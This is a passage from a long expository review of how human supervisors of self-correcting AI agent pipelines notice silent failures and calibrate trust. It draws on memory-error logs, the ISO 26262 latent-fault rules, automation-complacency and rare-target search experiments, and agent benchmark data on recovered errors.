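However, Yu and colleagues excluded modules that failed without any earlier corrected errors, which were about a third of the failing modules in the test period. The 82% therefore corresponds to about 55% of all failing modules. A supervisor who took the absence of corrected errors as a sign of safety would have been wrong about the excluded third and would have had no way of knowing it.

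*M2-MFP* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system of this kind, which Huawei's cloud business uses on more than 400,000 servers. The system analyses the logs about every 15 minutes and alerts engineers when a failure looks likely. The logs studied in the paper covered over 70,000 modules with corrected errors, of which only about 2.4% failed within nine months. No engineer could usefully read such logs line by line. Engineers don't see the corrections until a program trained on past failures finds a suspicious pattern, which is a compromise between hiding every correction and showing them all.

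The compromise works only if corrected errors and failures are linked, and they aren't always. In *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and is common in AI processors. In two years of logs from 19 data centres, they found over 460 million corrected errors and 3,334 uncorrectable errors that required immediate action. The uncorrectable errors tended to occur together, but had no clear correlation with the rate of corrected errors. A rule that had worked for ordinary memory failed on high-bandwidth memory, so the researchers had to build a new predictor that also used information about the stack and sensor readings.

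Newer memory also hides more of the evidence. *Bit-Exact ECC Recovery (BEER)* (2020) describes chips that correct single-bit errors internally, where the rest of the computer can't detect them. According to *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), when these chips correct an error, they don't notify the memory controller, which manages access to memory. If several bits are wrong, the internal correction can also change which bits appear wrong from outside the chip. That could distort the information that Yu and colleagues found most useful.

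Correcting errors inside the chip is useful because it leaves fewer for the rest of the system to handle, though some remain. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors. Reporting corrected errors can also do harm. *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field* (2024) describes "storms", in which corrected errors arrive so fast that handling them makes the machine unresponsive. Some servers suppress the reports during a storm but log that they did so. Yu and colleagues used that log entry as one of the warning signs in their models.

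### How the road-vehicle standard limits latent faults

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets limits on hidden faults. It classes a fault as latent if it is harmless alone but causes a failure in combination with another, independent fault, and if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't notice it within a set time. A stuck memory bit is latent if the hardware corrects it on every read without reporting it. The car behaves normally, but the error-correcting code might not be able to correct a second wrong bit in the same word.

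To apply the limit, designers estimate how often each safety-related part will develop faults. They exclude faults that could defeat a safety function on their own, for which the standard sets a stricter limit, and calculate what share of the rest would be latent. The standard's target is at most 10% for the most demanding of its four safety classes, 20% for the second and 40% for the third. The lowest class has no target.

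Suppose the parts of a braking system develop 1,000 faults per billion hours of operation, ten of which could disable the brakes on their own. In the most demanding safety class, no more than 99 of the other 990 may be latent. Designers can reduce the number of latent faults by having the car test its safety mechanisms every time it starts, or by making the memory report the errors it corrects.

ISO 26262 doesn't apply to aircraft, but the 777 shows two limits of its approach. The failure of accelerometer 5 would not have counted as latent in 2001 because the unit detected it, but a machine can detect a fault without the people who need to know finding out. The software flaw would not have counted either, because the standard's percentages cover only random hardware faults. The standard deals with design and software mistakes through rules for development and testing, since such mistakes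 have no physical failure rate to estimate. Most faults in agent pipelines, such as outdated documents, ambiguous instructions and gaps in a model's knowledge, are closer to design mistakes than to broken parts. It would therefore be hard to calculate whether a pipeline met a 10% limit on latent faults, although its builders could copy the practice of regularly testing the mechanisms that correct errors.

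### What carries over to agent pipelines

A language model's weights do not wear out, so a corrected error is not a sign that an agent is deteriorating and will soon fail. But a persistent fault in a pipeline, such as the outdated tax note, acts much like a damaged memory module. If such faults cause most of a pipeline's corrected errors, both the corrected errors and the failures should cluster around a few documents, tools or types of request. The total number of corrections would not reveal these clusters.

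Finding hidden faults requires better records than most reviewer agents are likely to leave by default. The memory logs that Xie and colleagues used record the chip, row and column of each error. A reviewer agent that objects to a tax calculation identifies the faulty code, but not necessarily the note that misled the coding agent. Someone has to trace the error back to that note to see that the refund code might have the same problem.

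The memory studies also had thousands of known failures to compare with the corrected errors, because uncorrectable errors are hard to miss. Builders of a pipeline that fails silently have no such record, so they would have to check a sample of delivered results to learn which corrections had been warnings. They might have to repeat this whenever they changed the model, since a rule for ordinary memory did not hold for stacked memory.

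The 777 is a closer parallel, because wear explains only part of what happened. The unit had detected a bad source of information and excluded it, but the exclusion was lost when the unit restarted. Many agents also start each task with no memory of the last one, so the reviewer agent's objection would not stop a new agent from trusting the tax note again. Seeing the correction would help the developer mainly by giving them a chance to remove the fault, whatever they concluded about the pipeline's reliability.

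Someone other than the supervisor could remove the fault. The pipeline could send the objection to whoever maintains the documentation, or propose a correction to the note, and keep the developer's summary short. But the message would have to be more specific than the 777's "internal failure", which gave the engineers no reason to hurry. Someone who read "this note gives last year's tax rule" would know what to change.

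## Experiments on people monitoring automation that rarely fails

The 777's engineers could have read the maintenance message, and the crew of the leaking aircraft could have seen the control wheel turning. Psychologists have tested how often people notice such signs when a machine does most of the work. In the standard experiment, a volunteer oversees an automated system and has to catch any problems it misses, usually while doing other work.

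### The flight-simulation experiments

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early experiment of this kind. Twenty-four adults worked at a simulated cockpit on a computer screen. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. In another, they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A third window showed four gauges, which a computer monitored. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. If the computer detected this, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. If the participant didn't do so in time, the software reset the pointer.

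The computer's reliability, which is the same as its coverage, was the share of these malfunctions that it detected and corrected. For one group, reliability stayed constant, with the computer catching 14 of every 16 malfunctions for half of the group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For a second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

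The two groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later period. People whose automation varied were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, far more than people whose automation was constant. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, and the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

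In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the experiment with 40 participants. After about 20 minutes, the group whose automation had constant reliability was substantially worse at detecting failures. They also tested people who had only the gauges to watch, and these people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and people had difficulty detecting failures when they had other work to do.

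These experiments are weaker evidence about rare failures than they may seem. When the computer caught only nine of 16 malfunctions, it left seven for the participant every ten minutes, so failures in that condition were not rare. Yet those participants did no better than people who had two to catch. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that the constancy of the computer's performance dulled people's attention more than the rarity of its failures did. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same way form an early, fixed view of it.

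A supervisor sees this kind of constancy when a pipeline corrects its own errors. In pipeline A, the invented pipeline with 95% coverage, only one more task in 100 would fail if the worker's error rate doubled.

The participants also saw the corrections. In the more reliable condition, the red light signaled 14 corrected errors every ten minutes, seven for each malfunction that the participant had to catch. People still missed many of those malfunctions, which shows that displaying corrected errors is not enough to keep people watching. Every participant had the red light, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the corrections would have made people more or less alert.

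### A single failure after long reliable operation

Automation that misses an eighth of malfunctions would be unacceptable in a real cockpit. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People were more likely to catch the failure if it came early in the session than late, and they did worse when they had other tasks.

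*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested whether people could detect one failure over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" their monitoring, which also got worse with experience and with displays that were more demanding to read. The developer in the discount task is in a similar position after fifty clean summaries, and code is much more demanding to read than a gauge.

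In these studies, unlike the 1992 experiment, people monitored less well and trusted the automation more as reliability increased. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were worse monitors overall. Higher reliability could increase trust and reduce monitoring separately, so trust may not be the cause of the poorer monitoring. In that case, a display that lowered a supervisor's trust might not help them spot the next failure.

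### Rare targets in visual search

Anyone who looks at a malfunctioning gauge can see the problem, but a reviewer may miss an error in an agent's code because it is surrounded by many correct lines. The code also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. In these respects, reviewing code is more like reading X-rays. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals, and medical screening, in which an expert studies a complex image for as long as they choose.

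Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to search displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search a little sooner when they keep correctly answering that there is no target.

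In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed by people who could not correct | Missed at first by people who could correct | Missed after corrections |
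|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct themselves recovered well over half of the rare targets they had missed at first, and the remaining effect of rarity was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly causes errors of action rather than perception. But their participants averaged less than three seconds per display, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Supervisors who read an agent's code for several minutes are unlikely to miss an error because they responded too quickly. Those who approve results every few seconds would still benefit from a way to withdraw an approval.

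Rarity seems to affect slower and more expert searches too, although the evidence conflicts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave expert mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% when the cancers were mixed into their ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a comprehensive radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

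Making people search longer has not solved the problem of missed rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed, including one that made people wait before they could answer. In another, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not looked at, but they did not search more thoroughly or miss fewer rare targets.

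The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Supervisors of agent pipelines could have the same difficulty. If a reviewer agent removes nearly all errors of the common kinds, the supervisor will mostly face kinds they have seldom or never seen, such as an omitted refund rule that might appear only once in a year.

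### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. When a manual task competes with an automated one, people give more attention to the manual task because it will visibly go wrong if they neglect it. If the automated task still goes well, they have no reason to shift their attention back, and each hour without a failure strengthens the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

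This account explains why people who had only the gauges to watch did so well. It also allows for people looking at a problem without noticing it, which would be hard to explain if complacency only meant looking away. But people in the search experiments had no second task, so it is less clear what competed for their attention.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggest that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. They had 60 people each search about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the statistical models included mind wandering, target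 prevalence added little to their predictions of misses. Dewis and colleagues did not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect of prevalence, partly because some differences between their models were small.

One of their results suggests further caution. People who searched for rare targets reported more mind wandering than the others after displays that contained a target, but not clearly more after displays that did not. Nobody could know which kind of display was coming, so boredom during long runs of empty displays should have affected both. Perhaps some people realised too late that they had missed a target, as many of Fleck and Mitroff's participants did, and concluded that their minds must have wandered. In that case, the misses would partly explain the reports of mind wandering, rather than mind wandering explaining the misses.

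*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a study of 16 people supervising an automated system, also found no simple link between reliability and mind wandering. The researchers expected people's minds to wander more when the system was more reliable, but the two were independent. The study was small and its tasks differed from those of Dewis and colleagues, so it does not refute their findings. But it would be premature to assume that a reliable agent makes its supervisor's mind wander.

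### When checking less is rational

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and Complacency* that a missed failure does not prove complacency. People can look at only one thing at a time, so even an optimal observer with several tasks will miss some events. In the flight simulation, each malfunction lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at all four gauges every 30 seconds would catch only a third of the malfunctions the computer missed, even if they never misread a gauge. Moray and Inagaki argued that people are complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would.

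The same reasoning applies to delivered work. Suppose that checking one of pipeline A's results takes five minutes and catches half of the failures, and that each uncaught failure takes up 300 minutes of the supervisor's time. Without internal correction, the pipeline would fail on 20% of tasks. Checking every result would be worthwhile because the supervisor would spend an average of 35 minutes per task with checks (five on the check and 30 on missed failures) and 60 minutes without.

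With correction, the pipeline fails on 1% of tasks. The supervisor can now expect to lose 6.5 minutes per task with checks and three without, so they should stop routine checking. They will then miss every silent failure but be far better off than when they caught half of them. A psychologist who counted only missed failures would call this supervisor complacent.

People can also use the time saved on other tasks. In another experiment from Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, people did three tasks by hand and then had one of them automated for ten minutes at a time. Their performance on the other two generally improved, and they showed no lasting decline when they took the automated task back. However, they reported only 25–50% of the small irregularities that the experimenters had put into the automated task.

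The main complacency experiment is harder to explain as good time management. People whose automation had constant reliability missed more malfunctions than people whose automation varied in reliability, but they did no better on the joystick or fuel tasks, so any attention they saved brought no measurable benefit. An optimal observer would also have checked more often when there were seven malfunctions to catch than when there were two, and there is no sign that people did.

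Moray and Inagaki's supporters can point out that the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, and that performance scores do not show whether the constant group was saving effort. It also makes sense to check automation more often if its reliability keeps changing. So the experiment does not prove that the constant group checked too little, though it is evidence against the idea that they had found the best balance.

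People take account of what a target is worth. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people were better at detecting rare targets when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had more influence. This may be rational, since common targets with small rewards can earn more in total than rare targets with large ones.

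In a fair test of complacency, participants would know the penalties for missing a failure and for making a check, and would have enough experience or information to estimate the failure rate. Researchers would record when participants checked, perhaps with an eye tracker or a log of the files they opened, and compare this with the best possible schedule of checks. They would also count false alarms, because people who object to everything will catch every failure.

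For pipelines with silent failures, the best schedule must include some checks made only to estimate the failure rate. If pipeline A's coverage fell from 95% to 75%, it would fail on 5% of tasks. Checking every result would then be worthwhile again, because it would reduce the expected time lost from 15 minutes per task to 12.5, but a supervisor who had stopped checking altogether would have no way to notice the change.

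### Rare failures and the belief that failures are rare

Supervisors may check less because failures are in fact rare, or because they believe failures are rare. These two causes usually occur together, since people learn how often a system fails mainly by watching it. But either can occur without the other, and they require different remedies.

When internal correction works as intended, it makes failures rare. This rarity may lead supervisors to search less carefully, or to fail to recognise an error they are looking at, even if they have an accurate idea of the failure rate. Fleck and Mitroff told participants whether targets would be common or rare in the next set of displays, and warned them not to answer "absent" automatically. Participants who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest targets.

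Showing the supervisor the 19 errors per 100 tasks that pipeline A corrects would not change this, because the reviewer agent has already dealt with them and the results still contain one failure per 100. Becker and colleagues improved detection by planting known targets, and they think this worked by making people believe that targets were more common. But the planting also made targets more common, so the experiment does not separate the effect of that belief from the effect of encountering more targets.

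Seeing corrected errors could matter when the supervisor is wrong about how often a pipeline fails. Suppose each failure of pipeline A wasted 3,000 minutes (50 hours), and the supervisor thought it failed on only 0.1% of tasks. A five-minute check that catches half of the failures would appear to save an average of 1.5 minutes per task, so the supervisor would skip it. If the true failure rate were 1%, the check would save 15 minutes. If a list of corrections led the supervisor to believe the pipeline was less reliable than it looked, they would be right to start checking.

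But a supervisor who took the list of corrected errors as proof that the reviewer agent catches everything could check even less. The flight-simulation experiments can't show which reaction is more common, because everyone in them saw the red light. To find out, experimenters would have to give two groups the same delivered results, including the same failures, and show the corrected errors to only one group.

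## Experiments on how seeing errors changes trust

Seeing corrected errors helps people calibrate their trust in a pipeline only if it brings that trust closer to the pipeline's actual reliability. A person who sees an error can lose too much trust or too little. So if an experiment found that people who see corrected errors trust a pipeline less than people who don't, that alone would not show whether seeing the errors had helped them.

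Most of the evidence comes from experiments on decision aids, programs that recommend an answer and leave the choice to a person. People usually saw the aids' errors uncorrected, so these experiments show how people react to machine errors in general. An experiment with a human advisor is closer to the case of a supervisor who reads about corrected errors.

### Abandoning an aid that outperforms people

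Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look at slides of terrain and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

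In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) measured the cost of such distrust. In five studies, people predicted either how well business students had done on their course or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own) would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw how the person's had, and others saw both or neither.

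The model was more accurate in every study. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were still among the people least likely to choose it. Seeing the less accurate human forecasts did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

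Participants may have been right to lose confidence in the model. In the first study, average confidence was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's results. The model typically missed a student's rank by about 23 percentiles, so the lower rating may have been more accurate. The mistake was choosing their own forecasts over the model's, which would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. The choice should have depended on which forecaster erred less, but participants seem to have given more weight to the fact that the model erred at all. A developer who learned that pipeline A makes 19 corrected errors per 100 tasks could make the same mistake by going back to writing the code by hand, if their own code would contain more errors than the pipeline's final output.

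Unlike these participants, developers can change the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

People lose more trust in an aid when it makes errors on tasks they find easy. In two experiments, people looked for targets with an aid that made mistakes either on difficult trials only or on easy ones too. In the first, the aid's misses were all on easy trials for one group and all on difficult trials for the other. People who saw the easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and their overall performance was poorer. Errors on easy tasks are a worse guide to a language model's ability than to a person's. Someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one, but a language model's strengths and weaknesses often differ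 from a person's.

A list of corrected errors would be mostly easy ones. In the earlier example of a reviewer agent that catches easy errors more often than hard ones, about two thirds of the corrected errors are easy, but over 90% of the remaining errors are hard. The supervisor would therefore read mostly about the errors that lower trust the most and least resemble those that remain.

### Errors that someone corrected in time

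Whether an error leads to a bad result affects how people react to it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants had to pick out an image they had seen before. In each of 40 rounds, they answered, received an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the final answer was wrong too. This suggests that a corrected error reduces trust less than a failure does, though it may still reduce it somewhat.

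Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied errors that were corrected before the final result. Each of 157 participants played a student planning a semester's courses with a human advisor, in a simulation made of screenshots and messages. For about half of them, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor at first failed to notice. Then either the advisor found the problem in a rule book, the advisor asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or an AI assistant monitoring the conversation flagged the problem automatically. The other participants saw one of the same three arrangements without an error. All participants ended up with a valid schedule, but they could not check it independently.

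Participants then rated how likely they were to use the advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Arrangement | After a corrected error | With no error |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor alone | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Advisor asks the AI to check | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Trust in the advisor fell in the same way. When the advisor worked alone, trust averaged 64 out of 100 after a corrected error and 85 without one. Participants also considered the advisor less expert, less honest and less well-meaning after an error, although missing a course rule is little evidence of bad intentions. They disagreed more about the advisor's expertise after an error, so the average reaction may describe few individual supervisors well.

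Participants trusted the AI assistant no more when it had caught an error than when it had found nothing to correct. On two of three questions, they trusted the advisor and the assistant as a team less after a corrected error. Based on the table, automatic monitoring appears to have reduced the loss of trust in the advisor, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out modest ones.

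These results come close to measuring how much showing a correction reduces trust. Much like the participants who saw no error, a supervisor whose pipeline corrects an error silently sees a smooth process and a valid result. If the two situations are comparable, showing the correction lowered trust in the advisor by about 20 points out of 100 when there was no AI.

The participants may not have overreacted. They met the advisor only once, and the advisor missed something, which is real evidence of unreliability. It would have been reasonable to lose some trust in the advisor while keeping full trust in the schedule. The lower ratings for the team are harder to defend, since the team had just shown that it could catch a mistake, though those ratings were also based on only one case. Because no wrong schedule ever got through, the experiment can't show whether the participants who saw errors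 would have been better at noticing a wrong schedule.

The advisor who erred was also human, which limits how far the results apply to agents. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person, so a coding agent might lose more trust than the advisor did. But supervisors may think of the coding agent and the reviewer agent as one product and credit it for correcting itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge two further limits: their assistant was always right when it intervened, and participants saw little evidence by which to judge it. They also measured what participants said rather than how they behaved. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that people's reported beliefs about an AI can change while their reliance on it stays the same.

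### Noticing that a system has become less reliable

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system using an aid that identified faults. They found that the aid's failures affected trust and complacency more strongly than its correct recommendations did. If supervisors of reliable automation tend to watch it too little, distrusting it somewhat too much after an error may bring their checking closer to the right amount.

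People can also react too slowly, particularly when errors come one at a time. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Its accuracy then fell by five or ten percentage points or stayed the same, and participants had to press a button once they thought it had fallen. They checked the aid's individual answers throughout, so they had far more evidence than most supervisors of agents have.

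Experience with a reliable aid made people slower to report a decline in its reliability, but also less likely to report one that hadn't happened. After 100 screens, people had an even chance of reporting a decline if the aid's reliability had dropped by 2.5 percentage points from 75%, or by 4.6 points from 90%. The second drop is more serious because it increases the number of errors by almost half. This doesn't mean that people judged the less reliable aid better, because the fitted model gave a typical participant a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the 75% aid when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid.

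By the model's estimate, a drop must reach 16–18 points to have an even chance of being reported after only 20 screens, though this extrapolates beyond the drops that participants saw. When pipeline A's worker gets worse, corrected errors rise much faster than failures. If people interpret corrected errors as they do the aid's mistakes, they might notice a doubling of the worker's error rate within a few dozen tasks from the corrections, but could easily miss it for hundreds of tasks if they saw only the failures. This is a good reason to show corrections, but a running count is enough.

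Supervisors get more one-sided evidence about an AI's errors than participants in these experiments do. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, people saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's after every trial. A supervisor who reads about corrected errors but not about silent failures learns only about the errors that did no harm.

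### Notices of corrected errors as false alarms

The argument against showing corrections is partly about attention. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was hard to read and required some mental arithmetic. One group had no aid, and a second had an aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. The third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

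People whose aid gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for people whose aid only missed failures. The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of genuine alarms, so they had learned to double-check alarms rather than ignore them. But they distinguished failures from normal operation less well than people who had no aid. They also kept watching the gauge when the aid was silent, even though its silence was always right, and their steering suffered. Checking without a warning could help a supervisor whose pipeline fails silently, because a lack of warnings from that pipeline doesn't mean the result is correct.

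Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. In other experiments, misses damaged trust at least as much, so which error does more harm probably depends on the task.

Many alarms in intensive care are accurate but need no response. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* describes these as temporary changes, such as a brief fall in oxygen, that usually return to normal within seconds. It cites a count of 950–987 alarms per day, of which 71% were valid and 15% false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms call for action. Although these figures come from different studies, together they suggest that around half of all alarms are accurate but need no action.

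Nurses react to such alarms much as they do to false ones. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* links alarm overload to mistrust, delayed responses and staff turning alarms down or off. In one study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found an average fatigue score of 27.6 where less than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 where more than 70% needed none. That survey compared different nurses at one time, so it can't show that the alarms caused the fatigue.

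A notice about a corrected error is like the alarm for a brief fall in oxygen, because both report a real event that ended before anyone could respond and left nothing to fix. If pipeline A sent a notice for each correction, its supervisor would receive 19 per 100 tasks. In the simple model, where a task has at most one error, all 19 flagged results would be right, and the one wrong result would arrive without a notice. A supervisor who inspected every flagged result would find no errors and would soon stop checking.

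But the likeness is incomplete. An oxygen level that has recovered may leave nothing to fix. The checkout page needed no action either, but the outdated tax note was still in the documentation after the reviewer agent objected, and it needed fixing. The simple model also leaves out that, in the image-editing experiments, results accepted after a failed attempt were more often wrong than results accepted the first time. A notice can therefore be a reason to inspect the result it comes with.

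An unnecessary warning also affects people differently if they can see what caused it. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) tested collision warnings in a driving simulator. Random alarms that drivers could not interpret reduced their trust and their response to later warnings. Both increased when the alarms were for situations that the system classified as dangerous but the driver did not. In an agent pipeline, "retry succeeded" is more like a random alarm than "the code used last year's tax rule", which gives the supervisor the cause of the error.

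Finally, people can read a record of corrections when they have time, whereas an alarm interrupts them. Dixon and colleagues suspected that the number of attention-grabbing sounds caused part of the harm in their experiment. A weekly list of corrections would avoid that problem, although someone would still have to read it.

### Rates, causes and severity

Information about error rates seems to help most when people can compare them with those of an alternative. The participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own could make that comparison, but they saw one forecast at a time and had to add up the errors themselves. Liang et al. (2022) found that comparing accuracy encourages people to use a decision aid. Tan and colleagues recommend that displays summarise an aid's history and trend, so that people do not dismiss scattered errors as chance, but they did not test such a display.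 A supervisor of pipeline A who saw only "19 errors corrected" would probably be more alarmed than informed. They would also need the number of tasks, the number of known failures and some idea of how often the work goes wrong when people do it.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell people why an aid makes errors. The explanation in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies prevented people from rejecting a reliable aid, but an explanation that excuses every error will also keep people relying on an unreliable one. Showing people how an aid works is not enough either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who saw an aid's workings followed its wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for people who did not, a difference that could be chance. An explanation should be more useful if it tells people where to expect the next error. The researchers who studied easy errors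 recommended telling people specifically what the automation cannot do, so that they can trust it on some tasks and not on others.

There is less evidence that severity labels would help. People already react more strongly to errors with bad outcomes, which is sensible when they are judging how much a failure matters but misleading when they are estimating how often a worker errs. The coding agent misread the tax rule in the same way on the checkout page and in the refund code, but the reviewer agent caught only the checkout mistake. Labeling that mistake minor because it was caught would hide the reason to look for the one in the refund code.

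The corrections that lowered trust in Kim and colleagues' experiment came without any of this context. Participants learned that the advisor had missed something and that the advisor or the AI had then caught it, but not how often the advisor missed things, how many invalid courses the AI would let through, or which kinds of course were likely to cause problems again.

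## Benchmark tests of how agents recover from errors

Researchers who run benchmarks can count corrected errors, which a supervisor who reads only results can't do. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for checking each result. Researchers usually keep the trace of every run, so they can find errors that don't show in the result.

### How often successful runs contain errors

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use a computer's command line. The runs covered seven models, each in three agent frameworks (the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the output). An AI model drafted the labels for each run, and people checked and finalised them.

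The agents succeeded in 610 runs, and in 71% of these they had recovered from at least one error. A supervisor who assumed that successful runs were error-free would have been wrong most of the time. The other 1,184 runs failed, each with a decisive error that the agent never corrected. Only about 27% of the runs that contained an error ended in success. The agents probably corrected a larger share of individual errors, since failed runs can also contain corrected errors.

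The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The newer figures come from agents that control robots. In *LEAF* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 50% of tasks on its first attempt, and 87% of those successes contained an error that it had repaired. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 47.5%, and 68% of its successes contained a repaired error. If every failed attempt also contained an error, GPT-6 Astra recovered in about 47% of its attempts with errors and Opus 5.5 in about 38%. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that agents recovered from 57.7% of 12,163 failed robot actions by the end of the episode. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of the 28 planning tasks in which it made an execution error, such as malformed code, and Opus 5.5 completed 48 of 105.

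Robot tasks differ too much from command-line tasks for these numbers to show a trend, but the numbers do suggest that stronger models still make many errors before reaching a correct result. None of the figures comes near the 95% coverage of the hypothetical pipeline A, but the tests mostly measured agents working alone on tasks that researchers chose for their difficulty.

*LEAF* is also an exception to the earlier finding that retries help less than independent attempts would. Within three attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 86.7% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 82.5%, close to the 87.5% and 85.5% expected if the attempts were independent. Many first attempts failed because of hidden features of the objects, such as their shape or weight. A failed attempt can reveal such a feature, which may be why retries succeeded so often.

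### How long a failing run looks healthy

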